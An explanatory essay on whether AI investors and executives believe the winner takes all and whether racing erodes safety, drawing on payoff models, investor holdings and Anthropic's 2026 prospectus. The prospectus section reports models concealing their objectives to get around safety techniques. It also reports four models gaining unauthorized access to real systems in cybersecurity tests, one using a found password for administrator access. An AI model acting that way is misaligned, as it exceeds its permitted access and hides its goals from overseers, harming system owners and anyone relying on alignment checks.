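# Winner-take-all beliefs among AI investors and the trade of safety for speed

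## What it means to believe that the winner takes all

In a winner-take-all contest, the first or best competitor gets nearly the whole prize and the others get nearly nothing. Elections for a single seat and races for a patent work this way. Some investors and executives in artificial intelligence (AI) believe that their industry does too. They expect the first company to build very powerful AI to collect almost all of the profit or power. The belief matters for safety because testing an AI model takes time, and a company racing to be first has little to spare. It mainly concerns the frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others), which train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. How many people hold the belief, whether it is true, and whether it leads companies to trade safety for speed are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

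Suppose a company has finished a model and can either release it today or test it for three more months while a rival catches up. The market is worth 100 in total, of which F goes to whoever comes first and the rest to whoever comes second. Releasing today secures first place, while waiting leaves the company with a 50 percent chance of it. A ruinous flaw would leave the company with nothing, and the extra testing would cut the chance of such a flaw to 1 percent. Waiting is then worth 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 whatever the value of F, because the company is equally likely to get either share. Releasing today is worth F times the chance that the model has no such flaw, so it is worth more than waiting as long as the chance of a flaw is below 1 − 49.5/F.

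| First place gets | Second place gets | Chance of a ruinous flaw below which releasing today pays |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1% |
| 60 | 40 | 17.5% |
| 80 | 20 | 38% |
| 100 | 0 | 50.5% |

The model, the tests and the rival are the same in every row, and only the value of second place differs. That difference is enough to move the company from accepting almost no risk of ruin to accepting a 50% chance of it. The prize spread is the difference between what the winner and the losers receive. The two middle rows show winner-take-most contests, in which the winner gets the largest share but the loser keeps something of value.

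These numbers are invented, but economists build the same quantity into formal models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the decision to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as competent humans across all cognitive work. The company that deploys first receives

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

where S is the second mover's share of the market, π the chance that the AI behaves as its makers intend, V the value of the market, D the cost of a global catastrophe and I the investment. Strict winner-take-all means that S is about zero. As S falls, the first mover gains and less remains for a company that waits.

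### Three claims about the prize

People who say the winner will take all can mean that one company will own the market, that one company or state will dominate the world, or that nobody will be able to catch up with the first developer of self-improving AI. These claims often appear together but rest on different arguments.

The market claim is ordinary economics. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) compares AI models with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies entered and lost money for years before one or a few survivors earned monopoly profits. Those markets became concentrated partly because of economies of scale, user inertia, feedback from user data, and network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it. AI also has economies of scale, and the cost of training a leading model is rising so fast that a market of a given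 size can support fewer and fewer companies. Its network effects are much weaker, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another signs up. The market is growing as well as the costs, and Korinek and Vipra leave open which will grow faster. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) rejects the market claim outright, arguing that models have become commodities.

The claim about domination goes much further. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes this definition and applies it to both states and companies. Other writers use the term more loosely, for a lead that would let its holder dominate all rivals commercially, militarily or politically.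 *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects the reasons people give for expecting such an advantage: AI might design new weapons, build missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, or run cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating.

Governments hear this version most. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite doubters such as the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart an attempt to neutralise a nuclear deterrent even if the attacker had superintelligent AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the size of the lead also matters, since an AI at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. If so, a company or state would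 have to arrive first by a wide margin to win.

The last claim is that rivals will never catch up with the first developer to reach recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. As Amadori and colleagues set out the argument, better AI does faster research, which produces still better AI, so any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen. Korinek and Vipra describe the same loop but add the condition that further progress must not become harder too quickly. Anthropic names other things that could slow the loop, including shortages of computing power and energy, and any parts of the process that have not sped up, since these limit the pace of the whole. At Anthropic itself, human review of code became a bottleneck once AI was writing most of it. A rival could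 also catch up by stealing the leader's model. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "durable lead assumption" for the idea that a temporary advantage in speed becomes a permanent position, and disputes it, partly on the record of how long leads in AI have lasted.

A runaway lead would make both monopoly and domination more likely, but neither depends on it. A company could monopolize the market through scale and customer habit even if its AI never improved itself. It could also hold a long lead in capability while most customers chose the second-best model because it was good enough and cheaper. Investors can back self-improving AI without betting that the first company to achieve it will be impossible to catch. GV, the venture fund of Google's parent Alphabet, co-led a $650 million investment in a startup that aims to build AI able to improve its own code, at a valuation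 of $4.65 billion, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*. That stake could earn a large return even if several such companies shared the market.

The claims also differ in how bad it is to come second. A company that loses a market loses its investment, so at worst it is left with roughly nothing. A state whose rival has a decisive strategic advantage may lose control of its own affairs, which is worse than never having competed. Someone who believes in domination therefore has reason to take larger risks than someone who believes only in monopoly.

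### The prize and the rivals

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list beliefs about what the winner will get and beliefs about what the other competitors will do as separate assumptions behind the case for racing. A company may be convinced that the winner will get everything and still take its time testing, because it thinks nobody else is close. Another may expect only a modest prize but hurry because a rival is about to release.

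In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and Amodei's next remark, that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The obstacle he named, the conduct of rivals, would remain even if everyone thought the prize somewhat smaller.

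Game theory has standard tools for choices of this kind. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. The prisoner's dilemma is a game whose single Nash equilibrium leaves both players worse off than they could have been. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it to describe the AI race as advocates of racing see it. Their players are mainly states, but the table works equally well for two companies, and only the order of the numbers matters:

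| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

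The 4 in this table represents the belief about the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower it to 3, arguing that a lone racer might well fail to gain domination, and they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 to reflect the danger of catastrophe. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that is best whatever the other side does. But a player still never loses by racing, which yields the same 3 as restraint against a rival that holds back, and 1 rather than 0 against a rival that races. Mutual restraint is now a Nash equilibrium too, though a fragile one. If the lone racer's payoff fell below 3, the game would become an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

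From there on, the choice depends on beliefs about rivals. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar turning point. While the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, the firm wants to stop if and only if the rival stops.

Companies may also take too much risk for a reason that has little to do with winning. An externality is harm that a decision causes to others and that the decision-maker leaves out of its calculation, as when a factory's smoke dirties a neighbour's washing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies this idea to AI and calls it a hazard externality. A catastrophe would destroy the stakes of every AI company, whichever one caused it. With three equal companies, each counts only a third of the damage to the industry that its speed makes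 more likely, and none counts the harm to everyone else. This would hold even if arriving first brought no reward, so evidence that a company takes too much risk is not enough to show that it believes the winner takes all.

### From belief to safety

AI investors would lose different amounts if their company lost the race. Venture funds back young companies, expect many of them to fail, and depend on a few very large successes. Cloud and chip companies invest in businesses that are also their customers. Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by November 2024, Korinek and Vipra report, and was then its exclusive cloud provider. Such an investor earns money from the computing an AI company uses, even if that company finishes second. Sovereign funds invest a state's money and may want access to the technology as well as a return. Public shareholders own companies such as Alphabet and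 Microsoft, which have large older businesses to fall back on. Staff with equity may have much of their wealth in a single AI company, and some of them also decide how long a model stays in testing.

Winner-take-all beliefs reduce safety through these investors only if four things happen, and any of them may not. Investors must believe that second place is worth little, and they must supply capital on terms that reward speed. The company must respond by going faster, and safety must suffer as a result.

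An investor who is sure that one company will win, but unsure which, can buy stakes in several. A high price for a company does not show that its backers expect a single winner. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a law article on insuring AI developers, Trout (2025) gives valuations of about 30 times the last year's revenue for Anthropic, 75 times for OpenAI and 800 times for xAI, and infers that the backers expect a very large market. A very large market with three profitable sellers might support the same prices. The terms of an investment can also limit how much an investor gains if its company wins. Microsoft's first $1 billion in OpenAI, in 2019, reportedly came with a cap of 100 times the money invested, and profit above the cap was to go to OpenAI's non-profit parent. In October 2024, OpenAI committed to restructuring.

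Relying on investors' money can pressure a company to hurry even if no investor tells it to. Many AI startups spend far more than they earn. Trout notes that a startup that fails to grow as promised can lose its backers, then close or be forced to sell to owners who will push harder for growth. A company funded by its own revenue faces less of this pressure.

Founder control can break the link between investors' beliefs and a company's speed. A founder with most of the votes can refuse to hurry, and investors who disagree can do little except sell or stay out of the next funding round. A founder who believes that the winner takes all can also race when investors would rather wait. Trout suspects that money explains only part of what such people do, and doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against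 a major accident. Leaders in the industry appear to believe that the race will decide the fate of humanity, and Trout thinks this belief shapes the competition whether or not it is true. Where this is so, the founder's belief affects the company's speed directly, and investors who share it may have come later, choosing the company because they agree with its founder.

Whether racing reduces safety depends on the kind of safety. Corner-cutting means doing less testing, safety research or safeguarding than a company would without rivals, in order to be faster. Competition discourages it where customers notice the result. A company that stopped its models from inventing facts would win business, so Trout expects rivals to spend heavily on that problem. Work on rare catastrophes doesn't win business in this way, and it uses resources that could go elsewhere. In Gan's model, a company divides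 one stock of computing power among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer, so using more for safety leaves less for the other two.

Speed can reduce safety even when nobody cuts safety budgets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. They also present the counterargument that safety researchers need capable models to study, and that capable models can do some of the safety research themselves, so faster progress may bring faster progress in safety too. If that effect were strong enough, a company could fully believe that the winner takes all, raise money on that basis and race without making its models less safe.

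## What investors and executives have said

Anthropic made a similar argument to investors in 2023. In slides that TechCrunch obtained that April, Anthropic wrote that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. It wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and expected to spend $1 billion on its next large model within 18 months.

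The forecast was that the leading companies would keep their lead. Because it referred to companies in the plural, it would fit a future in which two or three developers share the market and newcomers stay out. A company raising money has a strong incentive to make such a forecast, because investors who think the opportunity will be gone in two years can't wait for the next funding round. The slides show what Anthropic expected investors to find persuasive, but they are weaker evidence of what its founders believed.

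Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay of June 2024, that superintelligence would give the first state to have it a decisive economic and military advantage, and that this state should be the United States. He also defended speed on safety grounds. A comfortable lead over China, he wrote, would let the United States give up part of it to slow down at the most dangerous moment, while a narrow lead would force both sides to rush. This case for hurrying now in order to be careful later works only if the leader does slow down when the time comes. Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund named after the essay, so he gains when other investors come to share his view of AI.

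Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, a major backer of OpenAI, talks more about how much there is to win. In June 2024 he told SoftBank's shareholders to expect artificial superintelligence, 10,000 times as clever as a human, within about ten years. A year later he told them that SoftBank should become the leading platform provider for it, and compared this with the positions of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Each of those companies dominates some market, but they also compete in cloud computing, where all three make large profits. The comparison fits a winner-take-most market at least as well as a winner-take-all one.

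### The risk of spending too little

Two other well-known remarks are about the risk of building too much or too little computing capacity, not about safety. On an earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet told analysts that underinvesting was a much greater risk for the company than overinvesting, partly because Alphabet could put excess infrastructure to other uses. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that Meta would run a greater risk by building too slowly if superintelligence came early.

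A textbook problem in operations research shows how a company could reach Pichai's conclusion without thinking about a single winner at all. A newspaper seller decides each morning how many papers to stock. If *u* is the profit lost on each paper too few and *o* the loss on each paper too many, the seller does best to stock enough to cover demand with probability

*u* / (*u* + *o*).

Suppose each dollar of missing computing capacity costs a company 60 cents in lost profit, while each dollar of idle capacity costs only 20 cents because the company can use it later. The formula gives 0.6/0.8, or 75 percent. Even with no rivals to consider, the company should build enough to have a 75 percent chance of meeting all demand, so it will usually have machines to spare.

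They matter when customers who cannot get service switch to a competitor and stay, which raises *u*. A winner-take-all belief is the extreme case, in which a company that runs short of capacity at the wrong moment loses almost everything. Zuckerberg's remark is closer to this extreme than Pichai's, because he was worried about Meta's position in what he regards as the most important new technology. But *u* can be high for many reasons, and someone who says only that underinvesting is the greater risk has not said that second place is worthless.

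A large building programme puts some pressure on a company to shorten the testing of its models, because idle machines cost money while testing goes on, but it does not determine how long the testing lasts.

### Those who expect several winners

Satya Nadella of Microsoft told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that he did not expect AI models to be a winner-take-all business. He said that corporate customers like to have more than one supplier and that open-source models act as a check on closed ones. A year later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Patel that he did not expect a monopoly in AI either. He compared the industry with cloud computing, where three or four companies compete and the cost of entry keeps others out. His view is compatible with the 2023 slides, in which several companies pull away from everyone else.

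David Cahn of the venture firm Sequoia Capital argued in June 2024 that computing on AI chips was turning into a commodity. He said the owner of an AI data centre has much less power to charge high prices than the owner of the only railway between two cities, because new competitors keep building more data centres. His argument was about data centres, so a person could accept it and still expect one model developer to win.

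These speakers have their own reasons to play down the chance of a winner-take-all outcome. Microsoft sells AI services to businesses, which buy more readily if they think no supplier can lock them in. The head of a leading AI company has good reason not to predict a monopoly in public, where competition authorities can hear it. Their remarks deserve as much skepticism as the fundraising slides, which may overstate the chance of such an outcome.

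*Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026), an analyst's newsletter, makes an economic argument for several winners. Many of the largest companies dominate their categories because they have strong scale and network effects and need relatively little capital. Industries that need a lot of capital, Hobart argues, tend to support several big companies doing roughly the same thing. Cloud computing has three companies with market shares above 10 percent, and Hobart expects AI to resemble it.

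Korinek and Vipra worry that the high cost of training could concentrate the market. A company pays that cost once, however many customers it has. But serving customers is a running cost, and each new customer needs more computing. The company with the best model therefore can't take over the whole market in a month, as a maker of ordinary software might, because it wouldn't have enough chips. If both costs stay high, the likely result is a small group of sellers, as Amodei described.

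Hobart also observes that AI companies tend to be known for having either the best model or the cheapest one that is good enough, which leaves room for a cheaper runner-up.

### Anthropic's prospectus

In October 2026 Anthropic had to describe its prospects under stricter rules. Before a company first sells shares to the American public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it must file a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors can sue over false statements or important omissions in it. Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October. Ingram (2026) reports in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* that the company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, and that trading began the next day in the largest IPO in history.

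The threat of lawsuits makes a prospectus more reliable than a pitch on matters of fact, but it also leads lawyers to list as many risks as they can. A company may be sued for leaving out a risk and loses very little by listing one that never comes about. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. The prospectus of SpaceX, which Ortutay describes as a rival, has 38 out of more than 250. The length suggests that Anthropic saw more to warn about, but it is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks any one of these dangers is.

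Other parts of the filing are meant to sell shares. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders write that they started Anthropic in large part to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company believes AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy" and have a greater impact than industrialization, electricity, semiconductors and the internet had. This is a forecast about the size of the market and doesn't address how many companies will share it.

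In *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (2026), the technology writer John Gruber argues that the IPO makes no sense if Anthropic is one company among peers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. He thinks it makes sense only to people who believe Anthropic is about to win a race to a superintelligence that will take over the world, and he compares this belief to the religious belief in the rapture. Gruber was responding to a late-September Reuters report on the prospectus, which had not yet been filed publicly.

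Anthropic's revenue growth could have given buyers a more ordinary reason to pay a high price. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a CNBC report that the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, up roughly 1,200 percent on a year earlier. Someone could pay a high price for that growth and still expect OpenAI and Google to prosper. Gruber, who is not a buyer himself, is interpreting what buyers must believe.

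#### Losing to rivals

The passage closest to a winner-take-all belief is about automating Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI companies, gives a close reading of the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. According to him, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to reach recursive self-improvement, and the company claims that its business will lose to its rivals if it does not. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts "closing the loop" at the end of a timeline of the company's work, dated only "20XX?", and warns that full self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control of AI systems.

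If Mowshowitz's paraphrase is right, Anthropic has told its shareholders that it must pursue a development it considers dangerous or fall behind. This is a strong claim about competitive pressure, but it does not imply that second place is worth nothing. Almost every prospectus warns that the company may lose to competitors, and a business can lose ground for years and remain valuable. The claim would also hold in a market where three companies all automate their research and only other companies that fail to do so drop out.

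Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks to humanity*, reports a related admission that Anthropic's success depends in large part on its ability to develop the best frontier intelligence. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others for a time in the third quarter of 2026, and that this was one cause of slower growth. According to Hobart, revenue grew by 45 percent that quarter, down from 144 percent the quarter before. Anthropic still kept its customers, but one quarter isn't enough to tell what would happen to a company that stayed behind for years, or that fell behind a rival whose AI was improving itself.

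#### Slowing down alone

As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic tells shareholders that it will accept evaluators placed inside the company but will take the other steps to pace frontier development only if the whole industry does. This matches its position in June 2026, when it supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026).

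A company in an assurance game would make this conditional promise, but so might a company that wants to race and expects nobody to meet its conditions, because the promise doesn't restrict it until somebody does. What Anthropic does to bring about those conditions is better evidence of its intentions than the promise.

*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the filing at length. In it, Anthropic tells investors that it has argued for regulation and expects to keep doing so, including for industry-wide standards on using AI to speed up AI development. The company warns that the rules it supports could limit how it develops and releases models, or "otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors". It adds that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds to scrutinize it more closely than "less transparent competitors".

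These warnings run against Anthropic's interest in selling shares, which makes them more credible than a similar line in a press release. They also show that the company sees a disadvantage in moving first on safety, even when the measure is only to publish more. Lansing is still suspicious and thinks Anthropic wants to keep control of regulation. The company opposed one California safety bill in 2024 and later endorsed a weaker one, and Lansing cites a Politico report that it has been quietly promoting its own federal bill. A company can want binding rules for everyone and also want them to suit its business, and the statements in the filing don't show how much each motive matters.

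#### Catastrophic risk

In the sentence that drew the most attention, which ABC News quotes in full, Anthropic reports that people inside the company and elsewhere have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, if developed without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic does not say how worried it is itself. Its chief executive has been more direct. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

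Readers of the filing disagree about how frank it is. Mills calls it unusually candid compared with other technology companies' filings: Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, and Meta's ran to 15,600. Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic has said elsewhere, and thinks the company played down the danger "quite a lot", along with its willingness to bear real costs for safety, to sound as much as possible like a normal business. Both can be right, since they use different comparisons. If Mowshowitz is right, the filing is a poor guide to how much safety Anthropic would give up or pay for, because the company had reason to keep quiet about that with people buying its shares.

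In a document for which it is legally liable, Anthropic warns that the capabilities of its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. According to Ortutay, it says the results could include "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", all of which could hurt the business. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made the same point about speed, and here a frontier company acknowledges it.

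Anthropic also qualifies the hope that AI will speed up safety work enough to keep pace. Its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and Nolan quotes its warning that misaligned behaviour by those models "could undermine that work" or introduce flaws into the training of later ones. Some models have become better at getting around safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well it has aligned them. Some of the risks had already led to incidents. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings. The company found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

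Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. It lists a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI as a risk to its own business. Gan's model likewise assumes that one developer's accident harms the others. The prospectus covers only the harm to Anthropic, which is unsurprising because a company must tell its shareholders about risks to them and has less reason to discuss the harm it might do to rivals.

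#### Who controls the company

Anthropic's public shareholders will have little power to demand either more speed or more safety. According to a report in The Register that Tsai quotes, the seven co-founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the board. Mowshowitz describes the founders as having even more power. He writes that they hold a special class of share and, together with the employees, can overrule the Trust, which will run the company only once enough of them have left. He considers the Trust good for governance but does not see it as an AI safety body.

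For Anthropic's speed, then, what the co-founders believe about the race probably matters more than what the buyers of its shares believe.

Financial commitments limit the founders' freedom. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, and expects it to need even more computing. Mills reports that some of these agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, even though customers can cut their use fairly quickly, and that missing one obligation could trigger defaults on others. To meet its commitments, Anthropic needs growing revenue, new investors, or both. Even a founder who doesn't believe the winner takes all would have to consider these payments before delaying a model's release by three months.

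## What investors' holdings reveal about their beliefs

An investor who believes one AI company will win, and knows which one, should put everything into that company. Few of the largest backers have done this.

Anthropic's listing made its ownership public. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6 percent of the stock after the offering and Google held 13.4 percent. Each owns more than the seven co-founders, who together own about 12.8 percent, as Siegler (2026) points out in *Big Tech's Anthropic Bonanza • Jensen's Path Back*. Both companies also train their own models, and Google's Gemini competes directly with Anthropic's Claude. In February 2026, Amazon also pledged up to $50 billion to OpenAI.

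Nvidia and Microsoft have also invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares and Microsoft about $1 billion in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent of it. Nvidia pledged $30 billion to OpenAI four months later and has also backed Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX.

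Venture funds have also spread their investments. Sequoia Capital backed OpenAI and xAI, then became a lead investor in Anthropic's $65 billion round of 2026. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* lists ICONIQ Capital as an investor in Anthropic and OpenAI, and D1 Capital as an investor in Anthropic and SpaceX. In *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, Mascarenhas compares the approach to buying an index fund.

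SoftBank is the clearest exception. In November 2025 it announced that it had sold its entire Nvidia holding for $5.8 billion while raising money to invest in OpenAI. The following February it pledged OpenAI another $30 billion. Founders and employees usually have concentrated holdings too, but they got their shares by working at the company rather than by comparing it with its rivals.

Many of these stakes are weak evidence of who the investor thinks will win, because the investor is also a supplier. Zinner notes that five of the seven companies in the private sale already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Anthropic has also promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Anthropic writes in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors"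 (quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Siegler, in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026), sees the stakes as hedges in case the big companies' own AI work fails.

### OpenAI's request for exclusivity

In October 2024, while raising $6.6 billion, OpenAI asked its investors not to fund five companies. Business Day's *OpenAI asks investors to avoid competitors, sources say* (2024) lists them as Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence (founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever), the search startup Perplexity and the enterprise search firm Glean. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024) reports that the request was not legally binding.

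OpenAI could make the request because investors wanted more shares than it had to sell. According to a Financial Times report excerpted by OODAloop, it got unusual terms because investors believed it could dominate the next wave of AI. That is some evidence of a winner-take-all belief, or at least a winner-take-most one. The request itself is weaker evidence, because training a frontier model costs billions and any company would like its rivals to have trouble raising money, however many of them it expects to survive. Clark recalls in *Will OpenAI’s Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?* that venture investors once routinely avoided backing competitors.

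Despite the request, Nvidia, Fidelity and Altimeter Capital, which all took part in the 2024 round, later invested in Anthropic. Altimeter was a lead investor in the $65 billion round.

### Why a spread of bets fits opposite beliefs

Suppose four AI companies will together be worth $10 trillion, and a fund owns 1 percent of each. If one company takes everything, the fund has 1 percent of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. If the four share the market equally, the fund has four stakes worth $25 billion each, which is also $100 billion. A fund manager who expects a single winner but can't pick it would buy the same portfolio as one who expects four winners.

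Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* argues that a winner-take-all market is unlikely because most institutional investors will in effect buy all the big AI companies. Broad buying helps weaker companies stay funded, but it can't make customers choose the second-best model. If one company pulled far enough ahead, these investors would own a piece of the winner and worthless stakes in several others.

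Valuations reveal more about investors' beliefs than a list of holdings does. Suppose one company will be worth $10 trillion and the rest nothing. Ignoring risk and the time until the payoff, an investor should pay the probability of winning times the prize, so a $1 trillion valuation implies a 10 percent chance of winning. (Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its last private round.) If the prize arrives in five years and investors want a return of 15 percent a year, they need $1 trillion to become about $2 trillion on average, which implies a 20 percent chance. If the company also issues enough new shares to halve current owners' stake, the implied chance rises to 40 percent.

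Now suppose that four rivals are worth $4 trillion, $3 trillion, $3 trillion and $2 trillion. Without the adjustments for time and new shares, their implied probabilities are 40, 30, 30 and 20 percent, which add up to 120 percent. Only one of them can win, so the probabilities can't add up to more than 100. At least one assumption must be wrong:

- The prize may be bigger. With a prize of $12 trillion the probabilities add up to exactly 100 percent.
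- Losing may be worth something. If the winner gets $10 trillion and each of the three losers keeps about $670 billion, the four companies are together worth $12 trillion and the prices make sense.
- The shares may be too expensive. Each company's price depends on the investors who like it most. Those who give the first company a 40 percent chance may give the others far less than their own backers do, so every price can look reasonable to the people paying it.

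In an efficient market, traders would correct the last problem by selling all four companies short, which means selling borrowed shares to buy them back later for less. Selling 1 percent of each would bring in $120 billion, and buying the shares back after the race would cost $100 billion whoever had won. But shares in private companies are very hard to borrow, so the excess can last for years. When an industry's valuations add up to more than any one company could plausibly win, that is a reason to doubt that investors expect a single winner.

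### Common ownership

Investors with stakes in several competitors might also want those competitors to fight less. Economists call this common ownership. In the usual model, the manager of company A maximises

A's profit + λ × B's profit,

where B is a rival and λ (lambda) is the weight the manager puts on B's profit. At λ = 0 the manager cares only about A, and at λ = 1 the two companies behave as if they had merged. Suppose first place pays F and second place pays S. By overtaking B, company A gains F − S and B loses the same amount, so the manager values the victory at

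(F − S) − λ(F − S) = (1 − λ)(F − S).

A weight of 0.5 halves the prize spread.

The manager does not necessarily become more careful. Suppose company A, from the start of the report, can release a model today or test it for three more months, in a market where first place is worth 100 and second place nothing. If a flaw ruins only company A, its rival gains the customers. Shareholders who own both companies then lose less from A's failure, but they also gain less from its victory, and the two effects cancel out. If the flaw destroys the whole market, as in Gan's model of a shared hazard, nobody gains the customers and λ makes a large difference.

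| Weight on the rival's profit (λ) | Releasing today pays below this chance of a flaw, if the rival takes over the market | The same, if the flaw destroys the market for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 0.25 | 50.5% | 38.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 25.8% |
| 0.75 | 50.5% | 13.4% |

Common ownership could therefore reduce accidents that hurt the whole AI industry, but not failures that only send a company's customers to a rival. Even at λ = 1, managers would ignore harm to people who own no shares.

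The best-known evidence that common ownership changes what companies do comes from airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu compared ticket prices on American routes with the overlap among the shareholders of the airlines flying them. They estimated that common ownership raised prices on the average route by 3 to 7 percent. They also used the 2009 merger of the large fund managers BlackRock and Barclays Global Investors, which changed the overlap for reasons unrelated to air fares.

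*Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), by Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone, reexamined the data from the original study. That study's measure of overlap combines shareholdings with the airlines' market shares on each route, and the reexamination found that the market shares produced the correlation with prices. This is a serious objection, because market shares and prices affect each other for many reasons. Other critics doubt that a fund with a few percent of an airline could influence the fare from Denver to Dallas. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023), by Miguel Antón and colleagues, proposes a mechanism that doesn't require funds to influence fares directly. Where owners overlap, it argues, boards tie managers' pay less closely to their own company's performance, and the managers compete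 less hard. The airline result remains disputed, and ticket prices are very different from decisions about how long to test an AI model.

#### Votes and information

Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop showed in 2000 how λ could depend on who controls a company. For company A and rival B,

λ = Σ *c b* / Σ *c a*,

where the sums run over A's shareholders, *c* is a shareholder's share of control over A, *a* its share of A's profit and *b* its share of B's. Suppose two shareholders each own and control half of A, and one of them also owns half of B. Then λ is 0.25/0.5, or one half. If the one with the stake in B gives up its votes in A, its *c* is zero and λ falls to zero.

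Anthropic's large corporate investors are mostly in that position. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N shares, which carry a normal claim on profits but generally no votes, and are held mainly by strategic business partners. Amazon and Google both hold them. Because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust control Anthropic, the formula gives it a λ close to zero unless the founders own a lot of stock in rivals, regardless of what Amazon and Google prefer.

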